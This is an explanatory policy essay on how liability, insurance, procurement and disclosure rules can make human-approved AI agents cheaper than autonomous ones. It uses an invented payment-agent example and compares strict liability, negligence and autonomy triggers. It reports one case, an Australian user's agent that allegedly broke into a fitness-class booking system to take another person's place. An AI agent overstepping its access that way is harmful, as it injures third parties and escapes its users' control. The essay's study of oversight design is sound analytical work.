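# Liability, insurance, procurement and disclosure rules that favor bounded AI

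## Why firms choose autonomy, and what a rule can change

Rules that favor bounded AI are laws and contract terms that make it more expensive to let an AI system act alone, or cheaper to keep limits on it, without banning anything. A bounded design limits what an AI system may do by itself. The limits can come from a narrow task, restricted permissions, or human authorization, where a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. For example, an accounts tool might read incoming bills and fill in the payment forms, but be unable to move money until a clerk clicks "approve".

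An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or editing files, to carry out multi-step tasks. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which act toward a goal on a user's behalf. Kolt's opening example is Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. An agent can also have a bounded design, such as a grocery agent that has a $100 limit or must ask before it pays.

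Bounded designs are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of 86 deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened.

### What approval costs

A firm that requires human approval has to pay someone to read each proposed action, and the system waits while they do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that agents generate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. The reviewer therefore sets the pace of the whole process.

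Agents appear to save a lot of time and money, but the savings are smaller once the work of checking their output is counted. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than human workers on tasks that both completed successfully, and that the two agents whose costs it estimated were 90% and 96% cheaper. These figures don't include the time or cost of having people verify the work.

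*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, estimates how much time AI saves when experts check its work. Experts working unaided took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 in wages, while reviewing one AI deliverable took 109 minutes, worth $86. OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts, but *GDPval* estimates that the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times when an expert reviews every deliverable and redoes the ones that fall short.

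GPT-5 is now an old model, and a better one leaves less work to redo, but not obviously less to review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated from the same figures that review time alone caps the speedup at 3.6 times, even if every deliverable is good. So as models improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and a firm gains more by dropping it.

Human review already takes up time and delays work at software firms. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favor of dropping human inspection, cites an estimate that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among team and enterprise customers of its coding agent, those who let an automated check replace approval of each action ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code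 changes submitted for merging). Anthropic sells the product, and customers who switched may differ from those who did not, so the 25% is a rough indication of the effect rather than a measurement of it.

### Four levers

Firms choose autonomy both because the output is cheap and because much of the harm falls on someone else. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class. The user's AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took a place from someone who had no say in how much freedom the agent had.

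Several firms may be involved in building and using such an agent. The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. Four kinds of rule can shift the cost of harm, or of autonomy itself, back to these firms.

Under negligence, a firm owes damages only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the elements in UK law as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm that follows from the breach, and loss. Under strict liability, a firm owes damages for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes this approach as bypassing the inquiry into fault. Suppose a deployer's agent sends a supplier's money to a stranger. To win a negligence claim, the supplier has to prove that the deployer lacked a safeguard a careful firm would have had, such as a payment limit. Under strict liability,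 it has to prove only that the agent's payment caused the loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US judges would probably not hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard the technology as useful to society. A legislature that wants strict liability will probably have to enact it.

Where insurance is compulsory, a firm can't run a system without cover for the damages it may owe. The firm pays in advance through its premium. If the insurer charges less for systems with human approval, the firm also has a financial reason to use approval.

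Government purchasing terms are conditions a firm must accept to win a public contract, such as a requirement that a person authorize every payment above a certain amount.

Disclosure duties require a firm to tell customers, regulators or the public how far a system acts alone. Compliance may cost very little. The pressure comes from how others use the information. For example, a customer may take their business elsewhere, or a victim may learn whom to sue.

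A legislature can apply any of these to AI in general or, as some proposals would, only to systems that act autonomously.

### The break-even condition

A firm that cares about profit keeps human approval only when the approval costs less than the damages, premiums and lost sales it avoids. In symbols:

C < (s × H) + P + M

C is the yearly cost of approval, in wages and delay. H is the harm that approval prevents in a year, and s, the share of harm paid, is the fraction of the harm a firm causes that it ends up paying for. P is the amount by which approval lowers the firm's insurance premiums. M is the profit on sales that the firm would lose without approval. We use profit rather than revenue because a firm that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving that customer. An insured firm already pays for expected claims through its premium, so a loss that the insurer covers should be counted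 under P and not again under s × H.

Liability affects s, insurance mostly affects P, and purchasing terms affect M. Disclosure can affect any of the three. Better reviewing tools lower C instead, and they may help bounded designs as much as a law would.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theoretical model around the same comparison. Each firm has a budget for verifying an agent's work and leaves a task unverified when checking it would exceed the budget. Firms that bear only a fraction of the harm spend less on verification than is best for society, and their spending falls toward zero as that fraction does. The paper names strict liability, mandatory insurance and audit-trail requirements as ways to raise this spending.

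The effect of the fraction is easiest to see in Lijo's version of the condition, which is stated as an error rate. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find a mistake, R the minutes to repair it, and c the minutes lost later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above κ / (c − R). With Lijo's illustrative figures of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. But as Lijo remarks, someone else often bears c. If the firm bears only a tenth of it, 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 5 / 50, or 10%. It would then be rational for the firm not to check a system that gets one task in eleven wrong.

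### An invented payment example

The example that follows is invented, and so is every figure in it. A firm deploys an AI agent that makes payments.

| Invented starting figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Payments per year | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful payments | 1 in 20,000, or 50 per year |
| Average harm from a harmful payment | $10,000 |
| Yearly harm without review | $500,000 |
| Genuine review of one payment | 1 minute at $45 an hour, or $0.75 |
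| Genuine review of all payments | $750,000 per year |
| Harmful errors that genuine review catches | 60% |
| Expected harm in the riskiest 5% of payments | 80% of the total |
| Share of harm paid by the firm | 10% |

Genuine review here means that a person reads the payment and stops it if it looks wrong. Nominal approval, which is recorded but rarely changes or stops anything, would cost less but catch fewer bad payments.

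Without review, the hypothetical agent causes $500,000 of harm a year, of which the firm pays $50,000. Reviewing every payment takes a million minutes, or close to 16,700 hours, which is full-time work for about eight people. The reviewers stop 30 of the 50 harmful payments, preventing $300,000 of harm, of which the firm would have paid $30,000. At the start, no insurer or customer rewards the firm for reviewing, so P and M are zero. The firm chooses autonomy because review would cost it $750,000 and save it only $30,000.

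Making the firm pay for all the harm would not change that, because full review would still cost $750,000 and save $300,000. Society would not want a rule that required the firm to review every payment either, since it would cost $2.50 for each dollar of harm it prevented. Although these figures are invented, the result matters for anyone designing a rule on the assumption that more human approval is always better, because high volume and rare errors are what make an agent attractive in the first place.

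Nearly all of the $750,000 review cost goes to payments that carry little risk. The riskiest 5% are 50,000 payments, which cost $37,500 to review. They account for $400,000 of the expected harm, and review prevents 60% of that, or $240,000. Reviewing the other 95% costs $712,500 and prevents $60,000. Reviewing the risky payments is worthwhile for society, but a firm that pays for 10% of the harm still refuses to do it, because it would save only $24,000 in damages and end up $13,500 worse off. A rule can change that decision by raising the firm's share above the break-even point of $37,500 / $240,000, or just under 16%.

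Online merchants already do this kind of selective review. They screened 21% of their orders by hand on average, down from 23% a year earlier, and declined 18% of the orders they screened, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). Merchants bear a substantial share of the harm because they lose revenue when fraud gets through. Their error rate is also 700 times the invented firm's, since 3.5% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent.

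### What a real analyst would have to measure

Payment volume, wages and minutes per review are in a firm's own records, but the remaining figures are harder to get. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook with its own formula for how much to delegate, lists the harm per unreviewed action among the quantities that no one has measured for agents in production.

Rare errors are expensive to measure. Lijo gives a rule of thumb: to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than q, an auditor needs about 3/q audited cases with no failures. For a rate of 1 in 20,000, that means 60,000 clean payments. At the invented price of $0.75 each, the audit would cost $45,000, more than a year of reviewing the riskiest payments. A one-minute look that misses 40% of errors is too weak to serve as an audit anyway. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 20,000, a set of 60,000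 payments will contain three harmful ones on average, and will contain none only about one time in twenty.

An average harm of $10,000 can also hide a few very large losses. One mistaken payment of $5 million would equal ten years of harm in the invented example. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

The analyst would then have to find out whether anyone can pick the risky payments in advance. The invented 5% assumes a good sorting method, but how well sorting works may differ even between systems that look alike. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's.

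The catch rate may be the least reliable figure. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's routine requests, and 13.6% blocked it. That result may not carry over to payments, because the task was coding and the testers had no project of their own at stake. If the catch rate is 13.6% instead of the invented 60%, reviewing the riskiest payments prevents only $54,400 of harm, and the firm would have to pay for 69% of the harm it causes for review to break even. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring reviewers directly, through their rejection rates, edit rates, review times, and performance on tests that insert wrong proposals but keep them from taking effect.

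Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. A firm that wants to cut its damages can therefore compare human approval with other controls as well as with doing nothing. Making the firm pay for a larger share of the harm will push it toward the control that prevents the most harm per dollar, which may be software or a lower payment limit. Under liability rules, the firm benefits from reducing harm by any method, whereas a purchasing term that demands human authorization rewards that step specifically, even where another control would catch more.

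Liability rules are meant to change the share of harm that a firm pays for, but no firm can calculate that share from its accounts. The accounts record what the firm paid in claims, but not the losses of people who never noticed the error, could not prove who caused it, or decided that a claim was not worth the trouble.

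## Deciding which AI systems the rule covers

A rule that makes firms pay for a larger share of the harm their AI systems cause must first define which systems it covers. The test for coverage, called the trigger, could be how much computing power was used to train a model or whether a system can send money without approval. The rule favors bounded designs for being bounded only if its trigger distinguishes them from autonomous ones. If it covers a firm's agent whether or not the agent needs human authorization, the firm still gains from preventing harm but gets no separate benefit from requiring authorization.

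Existing legal terms don't help much. The EU AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both agents that need confirmation for every action and agents that need none. Researchers and companies also disagree about what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. Anyone drafting a rule therefore needs a more concrete test.

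### Six possible triggers

Three different systems can run on the same large, general-purpose model. The first is a chatbot that only writes text. The second is a coding agent that can edit files and run commands, but asks the user's permission each time. The third is the same coding agent with its permission prompts switched off.

| Trigger | Covers the chatbot? | Covers the agent that asks? | Covers the agent with prompts off? |
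|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generality (a wide range of tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions to edit files and run commands | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than ten steps without supervision | No | No | Yes |
| Ability to take listed actions, such as deleting data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taking listed actions without approval | No | No | Yes |

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can measure it before release, but it doesn't change when a user turns off an agent's approval prompts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). A compute threshold low enough to cover those families would cover almost every agent in the index, regardless of how closely people supervise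 each one.

Generality as a criterion has the same weakness, although it rewards a firm for building a tool that does only one job. A coding agent may not count as one. Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code in an index of general-purpose agents because it can do other kinds of work by writing code.

A permissions trigger separates the chatbot from the agent, but it does not distinguish between the two versions of the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency, which depends on the tools a system can use, from autonomy, which is how far its design lets it work without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has low agency and high autonomy. A permissions trigger measures only agency, so it rewards a firm for removing tools but not for adding a prompt that checks with the user.

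Counting unsupervised steps separates the two versions, and a ten-step limit would not affect most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied. But a firm can decide what counts as a step. One command can run a script that changes a thousand files, and one batch can contain 500 payments. Counting minutes is no better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that faster models and agents working in parallel both shorten the time between human inputs, even if people supervise no more of the work.

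The most precise trigger in the table applies when an AI system takes a listed action without human approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly defines full autonomy as making decisions and putting them into effect without human approval, but this trigger covers only actions that can do serious damage. Data from Anthropic suggests that such a rule could leave most of an agent's work unaffected. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents using its models, the company estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A legislature could not simply adopt these classifications, because an AI model made them and some reversible actions are harmful.

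A rule that depends on approval can make it cheaper for a firm to approve payments without reading them than to review them properly, unless someone checks that the approval is real. In the invented payment example, suppose the firm must pay for all the harm from payments that nobody approved, while its share stays at the invented 10% for approved payments. If staff genuinely reviewed the riskiest 5% of payments, the firm would pay $153,500 a year: $37,500 in wages, $16,000 for errors the reviewers miss, and $100,000 for harm from the other payments. If clerks clicked "approve" on the same 5% without reading anything, the firm would pay $140,000 plus a little for the clicking. Under a rule that charged the firm for all harm regardless of approval, those clicks would save it nothing. It would pay $297,500 with genuine review and $500,000 without, so approval would save it money only by preventing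 harm.

### Aguirre's three-part trigger

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes treating the training or operation of a system that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the legal category that includes transporting explosives. Liability would be strict. It would also be joint and several, meaning that a victim could collect the whole loss from any one responsible party, which would then have to recover shares from the others. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

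A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any of several safe harbors:

- **Small:** the model's compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's proposed caps, which are 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) for training and 10^20 per second for running the model.
- **Weak:** it performs roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
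- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- **Passive:** it is "very limited in its ability even under modest modification to take actions", or to do complex multistep tasks, without direct human involvement and control.
- **Controllable:** it is provably safe, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

To use the compute harbor, the developer only has to supply credible estimates. For the others it would submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, to an agency or an auditor with credentials from one. Aguirre pairs this liability scheme with regulation in five risk tiers:

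| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus requirements such as a permanent kill switch |
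| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex actions without significant human oversight. The coding agent that asks permission would probably fall in the same tier as the agent with prompts off, because changing one setting turns the prompts off. If the underlying model is also general and at expert level, that tier is RT-3. The chatbot is harder to place. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but that classification depends on how easily someone can add tools to it.

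This seemingly harsh treatment of the agent that asks permission makes sense because a prompt that the user can switch off offers little lasting protection. A payment agent would have a better claim to be passive if the bank's server refused any transfer without a clerk's approval, because changing the agent would not remove that limit. The phrase "even under modest modification" gives firms a reason to build such limits.

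### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for US states. Aguirre is affiliated with the institute, but the bill's trigger is quite different from Aguirre's.

The ARCH Act applies to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure printed in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The developer's model must also be capable in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and capable of causing catastrophic harm. The developer is then strictly liable if the model does cause such harm, which means any of the following:

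- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, they are jointly and severally liable.

The bill excludes models that a developer designs and deploys for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment. However, the exclusion refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, while the liability clause uses "frontier AI model". The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), makes the intention clear, but a state adopting the text should correct the wording.

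There is no matching exclusion for human authorization. A general model above the threshold stays covered even if a person approves its every action, and one stated purpose of the ARCH Act is to give victims a remedy without requiring them to prove "absence of human control". The act therefore treats all three test systems alike. This makes sense for some of the disasters the institute has in mind, such as its summary's example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. Human approval offers no protection there because the person approving each step wants the weapon.

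For ordinary agents, the larger problem is who pays. The ARCH Act exempts deployers, end users, cloud providers, universities, and firms that build a model into a product or agent, unless the frontier developer controls them or shares a controlling owner with them. They remain liable under other laws. The bill also voids any contract that requires customers to reimburse the developer for this liability, because customers have little ability to test or safeguard the model. An exempt firm that switches off its permission prompts therefore faces no new liability under the bill. The developer could still charge more for unsupervised use or make prompts a condition of sale.

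In the invented payment example, $500,000 of yearly harm is far below the $1 billion threshold. The combined harm from more than 2,000 such firms using the same model would exceed it, if a court accepted that money sent to the wrong person is property damage. Even then, the developer would pay rather than the firms.

### Could a court apply a scale of autonomy?

A legislature could set liability by level of autonomy instead of using a yes-or-no trigger. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator who directs the work, at L2 a collaborator who shares it, and at L3 a consultant who gives advice. At L4 the user is an approver who steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer with an emergency off-switch. Other papers have adopted the scale. One of them, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification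 Framework (ARC)* (2026), requires stricter controls at higher levels.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, also has five levels but is designed for assigning liability, by analogy with self-driving cars. Users would bear most liability at Levels 1–3, more would shift to developers at Levels 4–5, and strict liability might suit Level 5. Interface argues that this division would encourage developers to offer Level 3 or 4 agents with control points such as approval of financial transactions. But the classification combines human control, breadth of tasks and access to tools in a single number. An unsupervised agent that only pays electricity bills would score high on independence from human control but low on breadth of tasks. Interface calls putting the levels into practice a key challenge.

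Even on the simpler scale, the coding agent with prompts off is hard to place. Unlike an L4 agent, it doesn't ask for approval before consequential actions, but the user can still interrupt and redirect it, which an L5 agent wouldn't allow. This setup is common. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often.

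Products also move between levels. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index span several levels. A single chat interface, for example, can go from answering questions at L1 to acting on websites at L4. Defaults change too. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default in February 2026 and now uses an automated check instead, so a level assigned to it in February would have been out of date within the year.

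*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can judge autonomy by reading code. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for turning language models into agents. Their agreement was 0.65 on how far a human was in the loop, but only 0.30 on what actions the system could take, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts would probably disagree more in court, where each side hires its own. Auditors could also misread the code, because an AutoGen agent set to seek human input "always" may still carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

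Testing the agent by running it avoids some of these problems but creates another. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent alone at first, then adding human help until it succeeds, and setting its autonomy level by how much help it needed. An unreliable agent with no permission prompts would need a lot of help, so it could get a lower autonomy level than a reliable one, which is the reverse of what a liability rule needs.

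A court has an easier job than an auditor, because it looks at one harmful action after the fact. With good logs, it can check whether a person approved a particular payment before it went out, without anyone assigning the system a level. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to scales because they put a chatbot and an agent that acts through other software on the same spectrum, though the two are structurally different. Scales may still be useful for setting insurance prices, where an approximate ranking is better than none.

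### When someone turns a passive model into an agent

A developer may sell a model that only produces text, and a third party may then add a little software that lets it browse, run code and spend money. AutoGen provides much of this software for free, and all ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could take actions. If the rule classified the original model as passive, its developer would have lighter liability even though the public was exposed to an autonomous agent.

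Aguirre anticipates this with the words "even under modest modification", but concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with weak planning ability, or building "oracle" systems that avoid answering questions about how to act. Both would make a model less useful. If courts read "passive" strictly, hardly any capable general model will qualify and developers will have no reason to try, but if courts read it loosely, the safe harbor will cover models that someone could turn into agents in an afternoon.

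A better approach is to apply the autonomy trigger to the deployed system rather than the model, and to make whoever removes a limit responsible for the result. Feng and colleagues take a similar approach in their proposed autonomy certificates, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. If a new tool or environment invalidated the certificate, the agent's developer would have to renew it. The deployer is also better placed than the model's developer to know whether the trigger applies. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in its records may be subject to later human review that the company cannot see.

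This leaves the model's developer with little responsibility for agents it could foresee and profits from, and the third party may be too small to pay damages. A legislature can partly close that gap by adding a second trigger for developer liability. The ARCH Act does this for catastrophic harm, including harm from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the developer has released for others to run and alter. The developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from such models for five years after release. For smaller losses, the institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorize joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

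## Choosing strict liability or negligence and working out its price

After deciding which AI systems a rule covers, a legislature still has to choose between negligence and strict liability. In the standard economic model, a firm takes the same precautions under both rules, but the choice affects how much of the risky activity the firm does. For an AI agent, that means how many actions it takes.

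### How much care negligence demands

The usual economic test for which precautions a firm owes under negligence is the Hand rule, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents (the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss). The rule comes from a 1947 case in which Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant aboard a barge that broke loose in New York harbor.

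In the invented payment example, genuine review of every payment costs $750,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of harm. A court applying the Hand rule would not find the firm negligent for skipping it. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% costs $37,500 and prevents $240,000 of harm, so a firm that skipped this check would be negligent.

The court should compare the cost of each extra precaution with the extra harm it prevents. Full review stops 30 bad payments a year, so it seems worthwhile once the average harm exceeds $25,000. Below that figure, a firm choosing between full review and none would leave its agent unsupervised even if it had to pay for all the harm. But a firm that already checks the riskiest 5% of payments would have to spend another $712,500 to check the rest, and would prevent the equivalent of only six more average losses, so the extra checks are worthwhile only if the average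 harm exceeds $118,750. A court that looked only at the totals could demand full review when the average harm was well below that.

The 5% check is much easier to justify. With the other invented figures unchanged, it still counts as due care unless the average harm falls below about $1,560 or reviewers catch fewer than 9.4% of the harmful errors they see. Real catch rates could plausibly be near that second limit, since testers in Anthropic's coding experiment caught 13.6%.

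### Why the number of actions matters

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules in a model of a firm or person whose activity can injure strangers. The injurer chooses how much care to take, x, and how much of the activity to do, y. In a simple version of the model, the value to society is:

z(y) − y × v(x) − y × l(x)

Here z(y) is the benefit of doing y units of the activity, v(x) is the cost of care per unit, and l(x) is the expected accident loss per unit. For a payment agent, one unit is one payment.

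A strictly liable firm pays for both its care and its accidents, so the same formula describes its profit, and the best choice for the firm is also the best for society. The firm takes each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and makes a payment only if the payment is worth more than v(x) + l(x).

Under negligence, a firm that takes due care owes nothing for accidents, so the last term drops out of its profit. The firm takes due care to avoid owing damages. But it makes every payment that is worth more than v(x), and other people bear the accident losses.

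Shavell's example is a careful driver who sometimes hits a pedestrian anyway. Under negligence the driver doesn't pay for these accidents, so may drive on a whim even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure. Careful taxi companies don't pay for them either. Competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the taxis, which leaves out the pedestrians' losses, so passengers take too many rides.

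In the invented payment example, the 950,000 low-risk payments cause $100,000 of harm a year, or about 10.5 cents each, and reviewing them isn't worth the cost. If the agent could make another 200,000 such payments, each worth 5 cents to the firm, a careful firm under negligence would make them and gain $10,000, while other people lost about $21,000. A strictly liable firm would not make them, because it would have to pay for that harm. For a payment in the riskiest 5%, review costs 75 cents and leaves $3.20 of expected harm. Under negligence the firm makes any such payment worth more than 75 cents to it, and under strict liability only those worth more than $3.95.

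The effect is likely to be larger for agents than for drivers. Driving for another hour takes an hour of the driver's time, whereas an agent's extra actions cost the firm very little, so the firm may have it take actions of very little value.

Under negligence, courts could control the number of automated actions by asking whether a careful firm would have automated a payment at all, but they rarely ask this kind of question. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether the driver drove more than was good for society. Shavell finds that courts can partly make up for this by demanding more care than would otherwise be efficient, which makes the activity less attractive.

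Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can also prevent losses. A supplier might report a missing payment while the bank can still reverse it, but has less reason to hurry if the firm always pays. A defense of contributory negligence, under which the firm isn't liable if the victim was careless, addresses the supplier's care but not how much risky business the supplier does. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity can achieve this. For the invented firm, the tax might be 10.5 cents on each low-risk payment and $3.20 on each reviewed risky one.

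### What each rule costs the invented firm

| Rule (all figures invented) | Payments reviewed | Review cost | Damages | Firm's total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays 10% of all harm | None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence, perfectly enforced | Riskiest 5% | $37,500 | $0 | $37,500 |
| Strict liability, firm pays all harm | Riskiest 5% | $37,500 | $260,000 | $297,500 |

Under strict liability, checking 5% of payments saves the invented firm $240,000 a year in damages, up from $24,000. Perfectly enforced negligence would also lead the firm to check them, since it would otherwise owe damages for the harm the check would have prevented. Under both rules, the other 95% of payments go out without review, so neither comes close to ending autonomy.

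Strict liability costs the firm $260,000 a year more than perfectly enforced negligence, or 26 cents per payment. It shifts this cost from the victims to the firm and adds no new cost to society, because the harm happens under both rules.

The extra $260,000 also gives the firm a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. Suppose a new software control would cost $50,000 a year and halve the remaining harm. A strictly liable firm would buy it and come out $80,000 ahead. Under negligence, a firm that already takes due care would gain nothing from the control until courts started to treat its absence as careless.

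### Why victims may fail to prove negligence

Shavell assumes that courts can tell whether a firm took due care and that lawsuits cost nothing. If both were true in the invented example, the firm would already be checking its riskiest payments. It isn't checking them, because victims recover so little of their losses.

A supplier who sues for negligence has to find out what checks the firm made, which may be recorded only in the firm's own files. The supplier must then persuade a court that a careful firm would have made a further check, and that the check would have stopped this particular payment. Even a strong case can fail on that last point, because civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not. If reviewers catch 60% of harmful errors, each supplier can argue that review would probably have prevented the loss. If they catch only 40%, every supplier could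 lose, and the firm would then owe nothing for skipping a check that costs $37,500 and prevents $160,000 of harm.

Strict liability avoids all of these questions, but some victims will still never make a claim. Suppose that, of every $100 of harm in the invented example, victims never claim for $40 and fail to prove carelessness for another $50, so the firm pays only $10. Strict liability would raise the firm's share from 10% to 60%. That would be enough to change its decision, since the $37,500 check would save it $144,000 in damages.

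A legislature's gain from strict liability depends on why the firm's share is low. If most victims lose in court because they can't prove fault, the gain is large. If most victims never realize that an agent made the mistake, better records and notices may do more.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for such abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks to others even when people do them carefully.

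The requirement that the activity be uncommon could become an obstacle to strict liability as more firms use AI agents. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. Even if courts did, the comparison with dynamite would fit the developer of a very capable model better than a firm that pays bills. The case for making the payment firm strictly liable depends more on the number of payments and the difficulty of proving fault.

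Strict liability doesn't work for harms too large for anyone to pay. Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that the developer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million. Weil calls such risks uninsurable.

Weil proposes to collect the missing money through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. A court would award them in "near miss" cases, where a system caused a harm that its developer could pay for but that was related to a much larger risk. If the invented developer faced two such cases a year, punitive damages of $49.5 million in each would make up the missing $99 million. A misdirected payment probably wouldn't count as a near miss. The Australian agent that allegedly broke into a booking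 system is a better candidate, because a more capable agent that did the same could cause far more damage.

Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behavior. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that this restriction has little to do with deterrence and that state courts could lift it without legislation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that legislatures put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and announce the new rules before the first case arises.

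A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which the LawAI commentary concedes is a formidable problem. In the invented case, if the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be about $5 million rather than $49.5 million, and no trial could settle which was correct.

Developers might also find ways to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. The developer in the example would then avoid $99 million a year in punitive damages while the public stayed in the same danger. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and replies that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. That seems right, but it means the court has a second quantity to estimate. Some catastrophes may also come without any near miss. In a post for LawAI,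 Weil acknowledges that liability doesn't work well for these, or for the risk that one lab's progress pushes its rivals to be less cautious.

### The case for existing law

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI is largely similar to traditional products and that courts can handle it by refining existing negligence and product law. Proving causation, for example, is also hard in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Some US courts therefore award part of the loss, in proportion to the chance of recovery that the doctor's mistake destroyed. Under the same approach, each of the invented suppliers whose payments had a 40% chance of being caught would receive 40% of its loss, and the firm would again have a reason to make the check.

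Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. US law generally holds manufacturers liable for manufacturing defects no matter how careful they were, while design defect claims usually involve weighing risks against costs. Some AI developers would therefore become strictly liable without a new statute.

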